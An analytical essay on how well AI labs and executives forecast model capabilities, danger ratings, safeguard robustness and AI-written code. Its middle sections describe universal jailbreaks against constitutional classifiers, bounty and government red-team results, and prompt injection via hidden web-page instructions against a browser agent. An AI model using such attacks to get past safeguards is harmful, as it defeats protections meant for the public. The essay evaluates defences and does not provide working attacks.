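Suppose a lab applies a rating as soon as it thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has crossed the threshold. If its estimates are well calibrated, only about one in ten models at that point will have crossed it. The policy may still be wise, because failing to protect a dangerous model is far worse than protecting a harmless one. *Risky Business*, by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praises OpenAI for rating ChatGPT agent this way. But a more cautious rule triggers the rating earlier, so a correct forecast of the rating is less informative about the danger.

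Developers could also make the opposite error and fail to notice that a model is already dangerous. OpenAI treats its test results as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because users may find better ways to draw them out after release.

The labs' danger ratings are probably sincere, though they still need an outside check. Labs may have a reason to exaggerate, because a frightening rating can make a product sound powerful. But OpenAI held Astra back to build safeguards that it expected to slow or block some legitimate work, and a company that only wanted publicity could have got it in easier ways.

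The evidence is better for cybersecurity than for biology, because a model can attack a well-protected test system on a computer, which can come close to the ability in the definition. After Astra found and exploited previously unknown flaws in tests, OpenAI said that it "meets" the Critical threshold, rather than assigning the rating as a precaution. OpenAI's November forecast that a model would reach High in the near future was therefore right about the ability as well as the rating. Even if GPT-5.3-Codex had not really reached High in February 2026, a model had passed that level by September, about ten months after the forecast.

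### A trial with novices in a laboratory

The tests behind the biology ratings mostly measure whether a model can answer expert questions, while the thresholds concern what people can do with its help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that came closer to testing this. The trial ran from June to August 2025, just after Anthropic activated ASL-3, and OpenAI gave its first High rating in biology during that period.

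The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little laboratory experience. They worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that stood in for more dangerous work, with goals and safety training but no instructions for the tasks. One group could use the internet but not language models, roughly the 2021 baseline in OpenAI's definition. The other could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

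The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Five of the 76 people with only the internet did so (6.6%), as did four of the 77 who also had models (5.2%). The difference was not statistically significant.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit from the models. Even if ten people in the model group had finished, twice as many as in the other group, the difference would not have been significant at the usual 5% level. The model group did better on four of the five tasks and had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the data and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing that few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

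Participants still found YouTube more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, those with models came to find them less helpful, while those without came to think models would have helped them more.

Models look much more useful for biology tasks done on a computer than for work at the bench. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with models also beat experts without them on three of four benchmarks. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. A lab that relied on tests like these would greatly overestimate how much its models help novices at the bench.

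The 2025 biology ratings were probably premature if High means that a model makes an ordinary novice much more likely to succeed in a laboratory. But OpenAI's definition requires only "meaningful" help and sets no number, so a 1.4-fold increase might qualify. An attacker could also spend longer than eight weeks. Biology experts who tried ChatGPT agent for OpenAI thought that inexperienced users would still need practical skills, and that the real threat was a resourceful novice who persisted.

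The trial is evidence that models were not yet giving many more people the necessary skills when Amodei's two-to-three-year forecast period began. It can't show whether they were doing so by July 2026, because the models improved a great deal in the year between.

### Forecasts of the trial

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the main outcome before the results were in. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report these median forecasts:

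| | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |

Most forecasters overestimated how well both the novices and the models would do. Superforecasters, who have a measured record of unusually accurate predictions, came closest. The other group, 30 biosecurity experts, gave median forecasts between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. The groups were small, so the differences between them are uncertain.

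Virologists did worst because they greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed at all. They were less wrong about how much the models would help. Their two medians imply that models would raise the success rate by a third, while the superforecasters' medians imply that models would double it. The virologists may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, much as OpenAI's staff had imagined GPT-2 being used by people as skilled as themselves.

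The survey had no separate group of lab employees, so it can't show whether insiders would have done better. But OpenAI conceded in June 2025 that its biology ratings rest on "hard-to-test assumptions", and the forecasters' errors suggest that informed people can get those assumptions badly wrong.

After the trial, forecasters' median probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage fell only slightly, from 0.3% to 0.2%. They would raise it to 0.7% if a later trial found that models increased novices' success rate from 5% to 25%, but they didn't expect such a result soon. Their median forecast was that 7% of novices in the model group would succeed if the trial were repeated with 2026 models, and 11% with 2030 models. Parry and colleagues note that models' benchmark scores have been rising faster than most forecasters expected,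 so these forecasts may be too low.

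## Expected resistance to jailbreaks

When a lab releases a model that it has rated as dangerous, it relies on safeguards to keep most people away from the dangerous abilities, so it has to predict how well those safeguards will hold against people who try to get round them. Labs worry most about universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that get a model to answer nearly all the forbidden questions in a field, such as chemical weapons. A universal jailbreak effectively gives the user a model without safeguards.

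### What Anthropic claimed

The best-documented case is a defence that Anthropic built for models past its chemical and biological weapons threshold. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the defence. Separate AI models, called classifiers, check what the user sends and what Claude writes, and stop the reply if it looks harmful. Anthropic trained them on examples that another model generated from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden topics.

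Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part. The researchers estimated from usage logs that these people spent 4,720 hours on it, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, so they reported "over 3,000" hours. The participants tried to get the prototype to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the relevant detail that a model without safeguards would give. They submitted 113 reports, none of which described a jailbreak that worked on all ten questions.

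This result depends partly on what counts as a success. Nine reports included more than six answers that met the half-detail standard. Another seemed at first to be a universal jailbreak, but the researchers traced it to a fault in their system setup and didn't count it. Excluding it is reasonable for judging the classifiers, but a real attacker could have used the fault.

The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the goal, since a partial one would also show a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because a novice would need correct help with many steps in a row. If an attacker needed ten answers and had an independent 60% chance of getting each one, they would get all ten only 0.6% of the time. But attackers can combine partial jailbreaks, which supports Willison's objection.

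The prototype was also too strict to use, because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. Anthropic built a more practical version that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, and tested it on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts. The classifiers reduced the share of attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. If prompts succeeded independently, someone who tried 50 of them would still get at least one harmful answer about 90% of the time. The thousands of hours of human testing were also done on the strict prototype, not the practical version.

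### The public challenge

On 3 February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of the system for a week, using eight questions about chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's web page announcing the paper, reports that 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge and had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did so on the last two. Anthropic judged that one of the four had found a universal jailbreak and that another was a borderline case.

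The rules made the attackers' work easier. They received automatic grades showing whether each answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker could learn only by trying the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could have investigated suspicious users and fixed weaknesses.

Sharma and colleagues had reported only that nobody had found a universal jailbreak so far, so the challenge didn't refute their paper. They had also written that vulnerabilities "will likely emerge with continued testing", and Anthropic had warned in the announcement that the classifiers might not stop every universal jailbreak. Anthropic also said it believed that the jailbreaks that got through would take far more effort to find. These expectations were sensible and the first came true within days, but none had a probability or a date. Before the challenge,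 Anthropic didn't publish an estimate of the chance that someone would win, which would have been the most informative forecast.

### What zero successes imply

Suppose that each of n testers independently has a chance p of finding a universal jailbreak. The chance that none of them does is (1 − p)ⁿ. A common way to find the highest plausible value of p after a test with no successes is to set this expression to 5% and solve for p:

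p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n

| Independent attempts, all failures | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 183 | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

The third row uses 183 testers, the number active in Anthropic's first programme. Their failure to find a universal jailbreak is compatible with a system that up to 1.6% of similar people could break. In the public challenge, one of 339 participants (0.3%) found a universal jailbreak, and four (1.2%) got all eight answers. If the true rate was 0.3%, a test with 183 people would find nothing 58% of the time, so the two results are consistent with equally strong systems.

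A forecaster needs a probability and not just an upper limit. Laplace's rule of succession, a classic method, starts by treating every value of p as equally likely. After n failures, it gives this chance that the next m attempts will also fail:

(n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

With 183 failures and 339 new participants, the rule gives a 184/523, or 35%, chance that none of the new participants would succeed. Someone who had read the paper and guessed the turnout correctly could have given a 65% chance that at least one person would find a universal jailbreak. The rule's starting assumption favours attackers because it treats a 90% success rate as just as likely as a 1% one, which few people would believe. The two tests also used different questions. Even so, the calculation shows that a test in which nobody finds a universal jailbreak gives little reassurance about a larger one.

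### Attackers who learn

These formulas assume that attempts are independent and that the chance of success stays the same, but real attackers learn from their failures and from each other. In the public challenge, all four successes came in the last two of the seven days, which would happen only 0.7% of the time if each success were equally likely to come on any day. Some of the delay arose because participants had to work through eight levels and Anthropic announced prize money only on the third day. But once someone publishes a universal jailbreak, the next person's chance of success may be close to 100% until the lab fixes the weakness.

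Counting messages as independent attempts is even more misleading. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of several later Anthropic systems. Bounty hunters sent one of them 569,000 queries without finding a universal jailbreak. If the queries had been independent, the highest plausible success rate would have been about one in 190,000. But according to a footnote, experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for this system, with substantial effort and automated tools. Many of the queries were presumably variations on the same ideas, and the experts had ideas that the bounty hunters lacked. Anthropic's method for extrapolating rare failures has the same weakness.

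Cunningham and colleagues also retested a system of the 2025 type. This time testers found four universal jailbreaks in 695,000 queries, after an average of 27 hours by their own estimates. Testers found none in the newest system in about 198,000 attempts and 1,736 hours. At the older system's rate, that many attempts would produce 1.1 universal jailbreaks on average, so testers would find none about a third of the time by chance. This result is weak evidence that the newest system is stronger, though it may well be.

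Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company's summary of this work, says that no universal jailbreak has yet been discovered and that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences. It does not estimate how long that record might last.

### Government and independent tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests safeguards in partnership with leading AI companies. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 says AISI had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. The forbidden answers obtained with these jailbreaks were about as accurate as those from a similar model without safeguards.

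Jailbreaking had become much harder, though. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests related to biological weapons. An expert broke the first in about 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the second took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. AISI links the progress to extra layers of protection at several companies, including Anthropic's classifiers. This supports Anthropic's belief that successful jailbreaks would take far more effort, although one pair of systems can't establish a trend.

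The improvement was also very uneven. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the non-profit FAR.AI, gives an example of a model that took about 5 hours to break on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other harmful subjects. More capable models weren't reliably safer either, and in AISI's data capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well systems resisted attacks. A lab's forecast about safeguards therefore has to specify the system and the subject, since it could be right about biological misuse but wrong about most other subjects.

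Expert hours may also become a less useful measure as attackers automate their work. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

Outside testers have since measured the cost of an attack in dollars. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), also from FAR.AI, compared four models under identical conditions in July. The testers jailbroke xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, but did not jailbreak Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

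Fable 5 had a worse start than that result suggests. In June, Europa Press' *Vulneran la seguridad de Claude Fable 5 en menos de 48 horas* (2026) reported that a security researcher had got past its filters in less than 48 hours. A jailbreak also prompted US export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that when the model returned, Anthropic had added a classifier that blocks that technique "in over 99% of cases". This figure measures how well Anthropic fixed a known weakness, but it gives little information about how the model will resist new techniques, because attackers will choose ones the classifier misses.

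### Forecasts that the problem will last

OpenAI faced a related problem when it launched ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with a built-in AI agent, in October 2025. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page, to make the agent act for the attacker instead of the user. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's security chief, described several protections at the launch, including systems for quickly detecting and blocking attacks. Fortune (2025) reported that users were sharing examples of successful prompt injections within days. These examples don't contradict Stuckey, who had said only that the measures would reduce the risk and had given no figure for how often attacks would succeed.

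In December, OpenAI made a clearer prediction, writing in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and that it expects to work on the problem for years.

OpenAI's forecast will probably prove correct, but it is an easy one. In February 2025, Anthropic had pointed out that researchers described jailbreak-type attacks more than ten years earlier, and that it still knew of no fully robust deep-learning model in commercial use. Anyone could have reached OpenAI's conclusion without its private data by predicting no change. A harder forecast would give, for example, the probability that an expert will need more than 20 hours to find a universal jailbreak in the next model. Independent testers could then check the outcome.

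OpenAI also expects its privileged access to help it find attacks before outsiders do. It trained an AI model to invent prompt injections and let it see the browser agent's private reasoning, which outside attackers can't see. The model found a new class of attacks, and OpenAI updated Atlas in response. OpenAI says some of the model's strategies had not appeared in its human testing or in outside reports. This access helps OpenAI find weaknesses, but outsiders can't tell how often it finds them first, because criminals with a working attack have good reason to keep it secret.

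## Predictions that AI would write most code

A lab can count the lines of code its own AI writes far more easily than it can find out who has a working attack on its products. Yet Dario Amodei was still defending his March 2025 forecast about AI-written code nearly a year later, although it included a number and a date and should have been simple to grade.

### The forecast

Amodei spoke on 10 March 2025 at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, whose president asked him how AI would affect jobs. He answered that "we are not far from the world" where "AI is writing 90 percent of the code", and said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all ..." (transcript, Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025).

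The first claim is a forecast with a final deadline of 10 September 2025. Amodei gave no probability for it, although in the same talk he gave a longer-range forecast a probability of 70 or 80 percent. The second claim is only about what may happen. Fortune (2025) quoted it correctly but soon dropped the "may", captioning Amodei's photograph with the claim that AI would be writing all code in a year.

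He said that people would still have to decide what to build, choose the overall design and judge whether it was secure, and that AI would make them more productive for as long as such work remained. He did not predict that companies would stop needing programmers by the date he gave, so the survival of programming jobs is not evidence against this forecast.

### Six months later

In September 2025 Amodei said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. The next month he told Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, that his forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at several companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei said this was true of many teams, but "not uniformly".

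Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, checked the claim that month in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* He relied on Amodei's public statements and on private conversations with Anthropic employees. He counted merged code, meaning code that engineers have added to a codebase that colleagues use or that the company might deploy. He excluded code that models produce during their own training, but included work that nobody would have bothered with before AI, as long as it was the sort of thing an engineer might do.

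By this measure, Greenblatt put the share at around 50%, though a minority of teams had reached 90%. Including single-use scripts would probably bring the company-wide share closer to 90% than to 50%, but he thought few people would understand the forecast that way. He concluded that the forecast had failed and expected it to come true 9 to 15 months after Amodei made it.

Greenblatt's 50% was an informed guess, and Anthropic has not published a figure for that month, but the guess fits figures the company published later. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude's share of merged code was in the low single digits before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, and above 80% in May 2026. Steady growth from 3% to 80% over that period would give 44% in October 2025 and 70% in March 2026. The real growth was surely not steady, but it would have to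 be very unusual to reach 90% by September 2025.

### Whose code, and which lines?

Amodei was talking about employment in general, so "the code" most naturally means all the code that anyone writes. Fortune read it that way at the time. On this reading the forecast failed badly. Around the six-month deadline, The Information asked Claude to grade the forecast. Claude gave it an F, citing industry surveys to estimate that AI generated about 40% of all code and 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. A year later the share was still not close to 90%. *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (Cross, 2026) reports a survey by JetBrains, which makes programming tools, in which 90% of developers used AI coding agents every week but AI generated only 47% of new code.

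Greenblatt called it charitable to apply Amodei's forecast to Anthropic alone, and on that reading the later figures support it much better. In May 2026 the company's official figure for Claude's share of merged lines was still only "more than 80%". According to a footnote, this is conservative because Anthropic can't trace all of Claude's work and because other software generated some of the remaining lines. If Claude wrote 82% of the lines, people wrote 10% and other software wrote 8%, for example, Claude's share of the lines written by either Claude or a person would be 82/92, or 89%.

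Anthropic gave a higher figure in the prospectus for its stock market listing, which it amended on 2 November 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (Europa Press, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in the amended version that Claude wrote more than 90% of code contributions in September. This is better evidence than an interview because a company can face legal claims over false statements in a prospectus, but "contributions" may not mean merged lines.

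| Which code? | September 2025 (month 6) | March 2026 (month 12) | Autumn 2026 (months 18 to 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All new code, everywhere | No, about 40% | No, probably under half | No, 47% |
| Merged code at Anthropic | No, about 50% | Probably not | Probably yes, over 90% |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including one-off scripts | Unclear | Probably yes | Yes |
| Code on some teams | Yes | Yes | Yes |

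Amodei later adopted a reading close to the one in the last row. In Dwarkesh Patel's *Dario Amodei*, a podcast interview from early 2026, he says of his forecast, "That happened, at least at some places". On that reading, the forecast had probably come true before he made it. A few days before his talk, a partner at the start-up investor Y Combinator had said that AI generated about 95% of the code at a quarter of its newest companies.

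The twelve-month claim did worse than the six-month one. By January 2026, Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, and an OpenAI researcher known as Roon both said that AI wrote 100% of their code (Fortune, 2026). But no company-wide figure was near "essentially all" in March 2026. Amodei had said only that this "may" happen, so the claim can't be strictly false. If he meant about a 50% chance, as CIA analysts tended to mean by "might", his Brier score is 0.25, the same as he would get by forecasting 50% for every question.

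### Scoring the forecast

To score the six-month forecast, a grader has to supply the missing probability. Greenblatt reasoned that someone who says "three to six months" probably has a median of about four and a half, which implies a chance of around 65% that it happens within six. Suppose that a sceptic had put the chance at 25%. On the merged-code reading it didn't happen, so Amodei had given 35% to the actual outcome and the sceptic had given it 75%. The sceptic's advantage is:

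log₂(0.75 / 0.35) = 1.1 bits

Greenblatt had not written down a full forecast of his own, but he guessed that he would have won "a little over 1 bit".

Amodei's loss of 1.1 bits is modest, covers only one question, and depends on what counts as code. If one-off scripts count and they pushed AI's share of code to 90% by September, Amodei wins by log₂(0.65 / 0.25), or 1.4 bits. Counting scripts would therefore shift the result by 2.5 bits, which is more than the gap between the two forecasters' scores under either definition.

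Extending the deadline by six months does not necessarily favour Amodei. Someone who gives an event a 65% chance within six months must give it a higher chance within twelve, and the sceptic must also raise their probability. The probabilities below the first row of this table are invented, and the outcomes are for merged code at Anthropic.

| Deadline | Amodei | Sceptic | Did it happen? | Result |
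|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 65% | 25% | No | Sceptic wins by 1.1 bits |
| 12 months | 90% | 50% | Probably not | Sceptic wins by 2.3 bits |
| 18 months | 97% | 70% | Probably yes | Amodei wins by 0.5 bits |

Amodei's loss is larger at the later deadline, because he should have been nearly certain by then. When the event happens, he gains little, because the sceptic also expected it by that time. The extra six months help him only on the looser reading, which counts one-off scripts. If the share on that reading had reached 90% by March 2026, he beats the sceptic by 0.8 bits at twelve months.

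Amodei's forecast was closer than a forecast of no change would have been. A prediction in March 2025 that Claude's share of merged code at Anthropic would stay at about 3% would have missed Greenblatt's October estimate by 47 points, while Amodei missed it by 40. By September 2026, the no-change forecast would have been wrong by almost 90 points. Amodei saw, probably earlier than most outsiders, that agents were about to replace copying snippets from a chatbot. But Anthropic took at least 14 months to reach the level he had expected in three to six. Greenblatt may also have been slightly too optimistic, since his forecast window closed in June 2026 and the first official figure above 90% is for September.

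### A mid-level engineer and the best competitive programmer

In early 2025, other lab leaders predicted when AI would be able to do coding work. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told the podcaster Joe Rogan in January that Meta and other companies would probably have an AI in 2025 that could effectively work as a mid-level engineer.

Zuckerberg didn't define "mid-level", but *When AI builds itself* describes how engineers progress at Anthropic. New engineers carry out tasks that someone else has specified, while more experienced ones are given a goal and design the approach themselves. Anthropic found that Claude succeeded on 76% of the most open-ended problems its staff gave to Claude Code in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. So in late 2025, one of the best coding agents in the world succeeded on only about a quarter of these problems, as graded by another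 copy of Claude. An engineer who failed three times out of four when given a goal would not usually count as mid-level. Zuckerberg was probably wrong about 2025, though perhaps by less than a year.

In a talk in Tokyo in February 2025, Sam Altman said that OpenAI's first reasoning model had ranked around one-millionth among the world's competitive programmers, a later one about 10,000th, and o3 175th. He said an internal model was already around 50th, and he thought OpenAI might reach first place by the end of the year.

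OpenAI entered its models in three major contests that year. In July one model came second in the AtCoder World Tour Finals, a ten-hour contest, behind the programmer Przemysław Dębiak. In August OpenAI's system scored high enough to come sixth among the 330 human contestants at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for secondary school students. In September its models solved all 12 problems at the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, where the best human team solved 11.

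Altman was right about one contest out of three and close in the other two. This is a good result, since he had said only "maybe". But the prediction required little private information, because anyone who extended the ranks he listed would also have predicted first place.

Altman's forecast probably did better than Zuckerberg's because contest problems are short and self-contained, and a computer can mark the answers. Labs can train a model on millions of such problems. Similarly, Amodei is most confident in the interview with Patel about tasks whose results can be verified. Much of a mid-level engineer's work, such as deciding what a vague request means, is harder to mark.

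### What the share of code leaves out

Patel objected that compilers, which translate code into instructions a processor can run, already "write" all software in one sense. Nobody concludes from this that programmers have nothing left to do. Amodei agreed and called his own 90% figure "a very weak criterion".

AI's share of code is a weak measure of productivity partly because AI makes code easier to produce, so people produce more code of low value. An engineer who used to write 100 lines a day might still write them while an AI adds 900 lines of charts and small tools that she likes having. AI would then write 90% of her code, but her main project would move no faster. Greenblatt gives this as a reason to expect much less than a tenfold gain from a 90% share, and guesses that the gain at Anthropic would be less than twofold. He adds that staff at an AI company may use its product as much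 as possible to learn how to use it.

Engineers also spend much of their time on things other than writing code. If writing takes up a fraction f of a job and AI makes it s times as fast, the whole job speeds up by:

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Amdahl's law, which comes from computer design, limits how much a job speeds up when only part of it gets faster. If writing code takes 40% of the time and AI makes it 10 times as fast, the whole job goes 1.56 times as fast. Even if writing the code took no time, the job would go only 1.67 times as fast. Anthropic has met this limit in practice, because Claude produces code so quickly that human review has become a bottleneck.

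Counting the lines each engineer produces is no better. According to *When AI builds itself*, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, which the company says "almost certainly" overstates the gain in productivity. The prospectus puts the increase at more than 45 times for the third quarter, but that figure is for the average engineer and counts code "contributed" rather than merged. Productivity did not rise fivefold between the two quarters, and a few engineers running many agents can raise the average a great deal without affecting the typical engineer.

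The two figures in the prospectus are also hard to reconcile. If output per engineer rose 45-fold and Claude wrote 90% of it, the other 10% is 4.5 times an engineer's entire output in 2024. Engineers are surely not writing that much more code by hand, so either Claude's share is well above 90% or other automated tools wrote most of the remainder.

### How much faster the work goes

METR ran a randomised trial of AI coding tools in the first half of 2025, overlapping with the period of Amodei's forecast. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

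The trial was small, and its tools are now far out of date. When METR repeated it with newer tools, the results suggested a speed-up. But many programmers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which made the estimate unreliable. The first trial is still a good reason to distrust what programmers report about their own speed.

Patel put the 2025 result to Amodei, who replied that the gains within Anthropic were "really unambiguous" and that commercial pressure left no time for tools that only felt productive. But he estimated that coding models were speeding up the company's overall progress by only 15% to 20%. He put the speedup six months earlier, at about the time he was calling his 90% forecast "absolutely true", at only about 5%.

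In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the estimate was much higher. The median response was that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, and cites METR's finding that developers overestimate such gains. Both estimates could be roughly right, since Amodei was talking about an earlier model and the progress of the whole company, which also depends on computing power and choosing good experiments.

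Some of the extra output is work that nobody would have done otherwise. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were valuable, but they didn't save Anthropic four years of labor, because the company would never have assigned someone to the work for that long.

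*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reports that AI was writing most of Google's production code by that month, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress. But a few weeks later, its AI chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described AI's help in building new models as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

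AI now probably makes many engineers at frontier labs considerably faster at writing software. There is much less evidence that the labs as a whole have sped up as much, and AI could write 90% of a lab's code whether the lab had sped up a lot or very little. Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI R&D work in September 2026, far below Claude's share of the company's code that month (Campbell, 2026).

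### Hype or a forecast worth rewarding?

Anthropic sells Claude Code, so its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has commercial reasons both to predict that AI will soon write most code and to say afterwards that he was right. Greenblatt took the failed prediction as some evidence that Amodei makes "overly aggressive hype-y predictions". He was more worried that Amodei wouldn't admit the prediction was wrong, because Anthropic wants the public to trust what it says about its models' abilities and dangers. Journalists repeated Amodei's words "absolutely true" without the qualification that followed them.

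Amodei usually responds that people misunderstood him. He told Patel that they "thought I was saying that we won't need 90% of the software engineers". Some people did interpret him that way, and the transcript supports his account over theirs. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude* also quotes him as saying that a company where Claude writes 90% of the code usually needs "just as many software engineers". But this doesn't address Greenblatt's question, which was only about the share of code.

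These defences deserve the charge of hype more than the forecast does. Amodei predicted a specific share of code by a date only months away, on a subject where his own company had the data, and the share written by AI then rose a long way. Few executives make forecasts that can be checked like this. If critics mock a forecast that was a year early and ignore those too vague to be proved wrong, executives will learn to be vague. Greenblatt worried that his own article would add to this problem, and promised to go out of his way to praise chief executives who make meaningful short-term predictions.

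He also suggested better things to predict over the next 3 to 12 months, such as which engineering tasks AI will be able to do alone and how much it will speed up Anthropic's engineers. If the company considered the share of code written by AI important, he wanted it to publish an official figure and explain what the figure included. *When AI builds itself* later did both, acknowledging in a footnote that Anthropic's leaders had publicly estimated 90% or more and explaining that this included scripts and experimental code. Publishing that explanation in October 2025 would have prevented most of the argument.

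Amodei has since made a more ambitious forecast. At Davos in January 2026, according to Fortune, he said that AI might be six to twelve months away from doing most or all of software engineering from start to finish, a range that ends in January 2027. In the interview with Patel, he expected end-to-end coding in one or two years, which he said includes compiling, setting up computing clusters, testing features and writing memos. This list gives graders a better starting point than "the code" did, but they will still have to decide whether "most" means most tasks or most of an engineer's working time, and whether it is enough for AI to do this work at one company.

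## Chief executives' predictions about coming models

Chief executives also make broader predictions about how capable the next models will be and when AI will surpass people. These are harder to grade than predictions about the share of code AI will write, because there is no unit for measuring whether a model is "smarter than any human".

Five of the eleven statements below come from two public collections, jessicata's *2025 in AI predictions* and AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). The other six extend the range back to 2022 and add cases where a lab underestimated its own systems. Each statement comes from a chief executive, a lab's staff or a lab's own documents, and its outcome is already known or should be by spring 2027.

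| Date | Statement | Deadline | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2022 | OpenAI staff bet on how many users ChatGPT would have after a week; the highest guess was 100,000 | Dec 2022 | A million in five days | Far too low |
| Spring 2023 | Anthropic to investors: makers of the best 2025–26 models will be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up" | From 2026 | The lead keeps changing hands | Wrong so far |
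| June 2023 | Sam Altman: hallucinations will be in "a much, much better place" | Mid-2025 | Rare in ordinary chats, common on hard questions | Half right |
| June 2023 | Mustafa Suleyman: hallucinations will be "largely eliminated" | 2025 | Still common on hard questions in 2026 | Wrong |
| March 2024 | Altman: GPT-5 will improve on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 did on GPT-3 | GPT-5's release | Length of tasks up 25-fold, against 36-fold | About right |
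| 2024 | Elon Musk: AI "will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | End of 2025 | It was not | Wrong |
| Jan 2025 | Altman: "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and change companies' output | End of 2025 | Useful coding agents, little sign of changed output | Mostly wrong |
| 2025 | Musk: AI smarter than any human at anything, by next year "for sure" | End of 2026 | Models still fall short at some office work | Almost certainly wrong |
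| 2025 | Anthropic: "powerful AI" will emerge | Early 2027 | Partly met | Open |
| June 2025 | Altman: 2026 "will likely see" systems that can "figure out novel insights" | End of 2026 | AI proved long-standing conjectures | Right |
| Nov 2025 | OpenAI: AI will be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026 | End of 2026 | The same proofs | Too low |

The share of hits in this table can't be used to estimate how often chief executives are right, because the predictions were deliberately chosen to include both hits and misses. The two collections are also biased. jessicata found that most of the graded predictions about 2025 overestimated AI, but warned that people who make notable short-term predictions tend to expect a lot. AI Forecast Ledger had settled five forecasts by September 2026 and counted one hit, but it looks for "the loudest public predictions". The hit came from an outsider,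 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had bet that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

### GPT-5 and the trend

Altman made his forecast about GPT-5 to the podcaster Lex Fridman. According to *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025), many people expected the model in 2024, but OpenAI first released several models under other names, and GPT-5 arrived in August 2025. Field's *GPT-5 failed the hype test* (2025) reports that Altman compared it to the first iPhone with a high-resolution screen and posted a picture of the Death Star from *Star Wars* the night before the launch. Many people were disappointed. Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of language models, wrote that "we have reached a point of diminishing returns". Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* disputes a growing media consensus that AI was hitting a wall.

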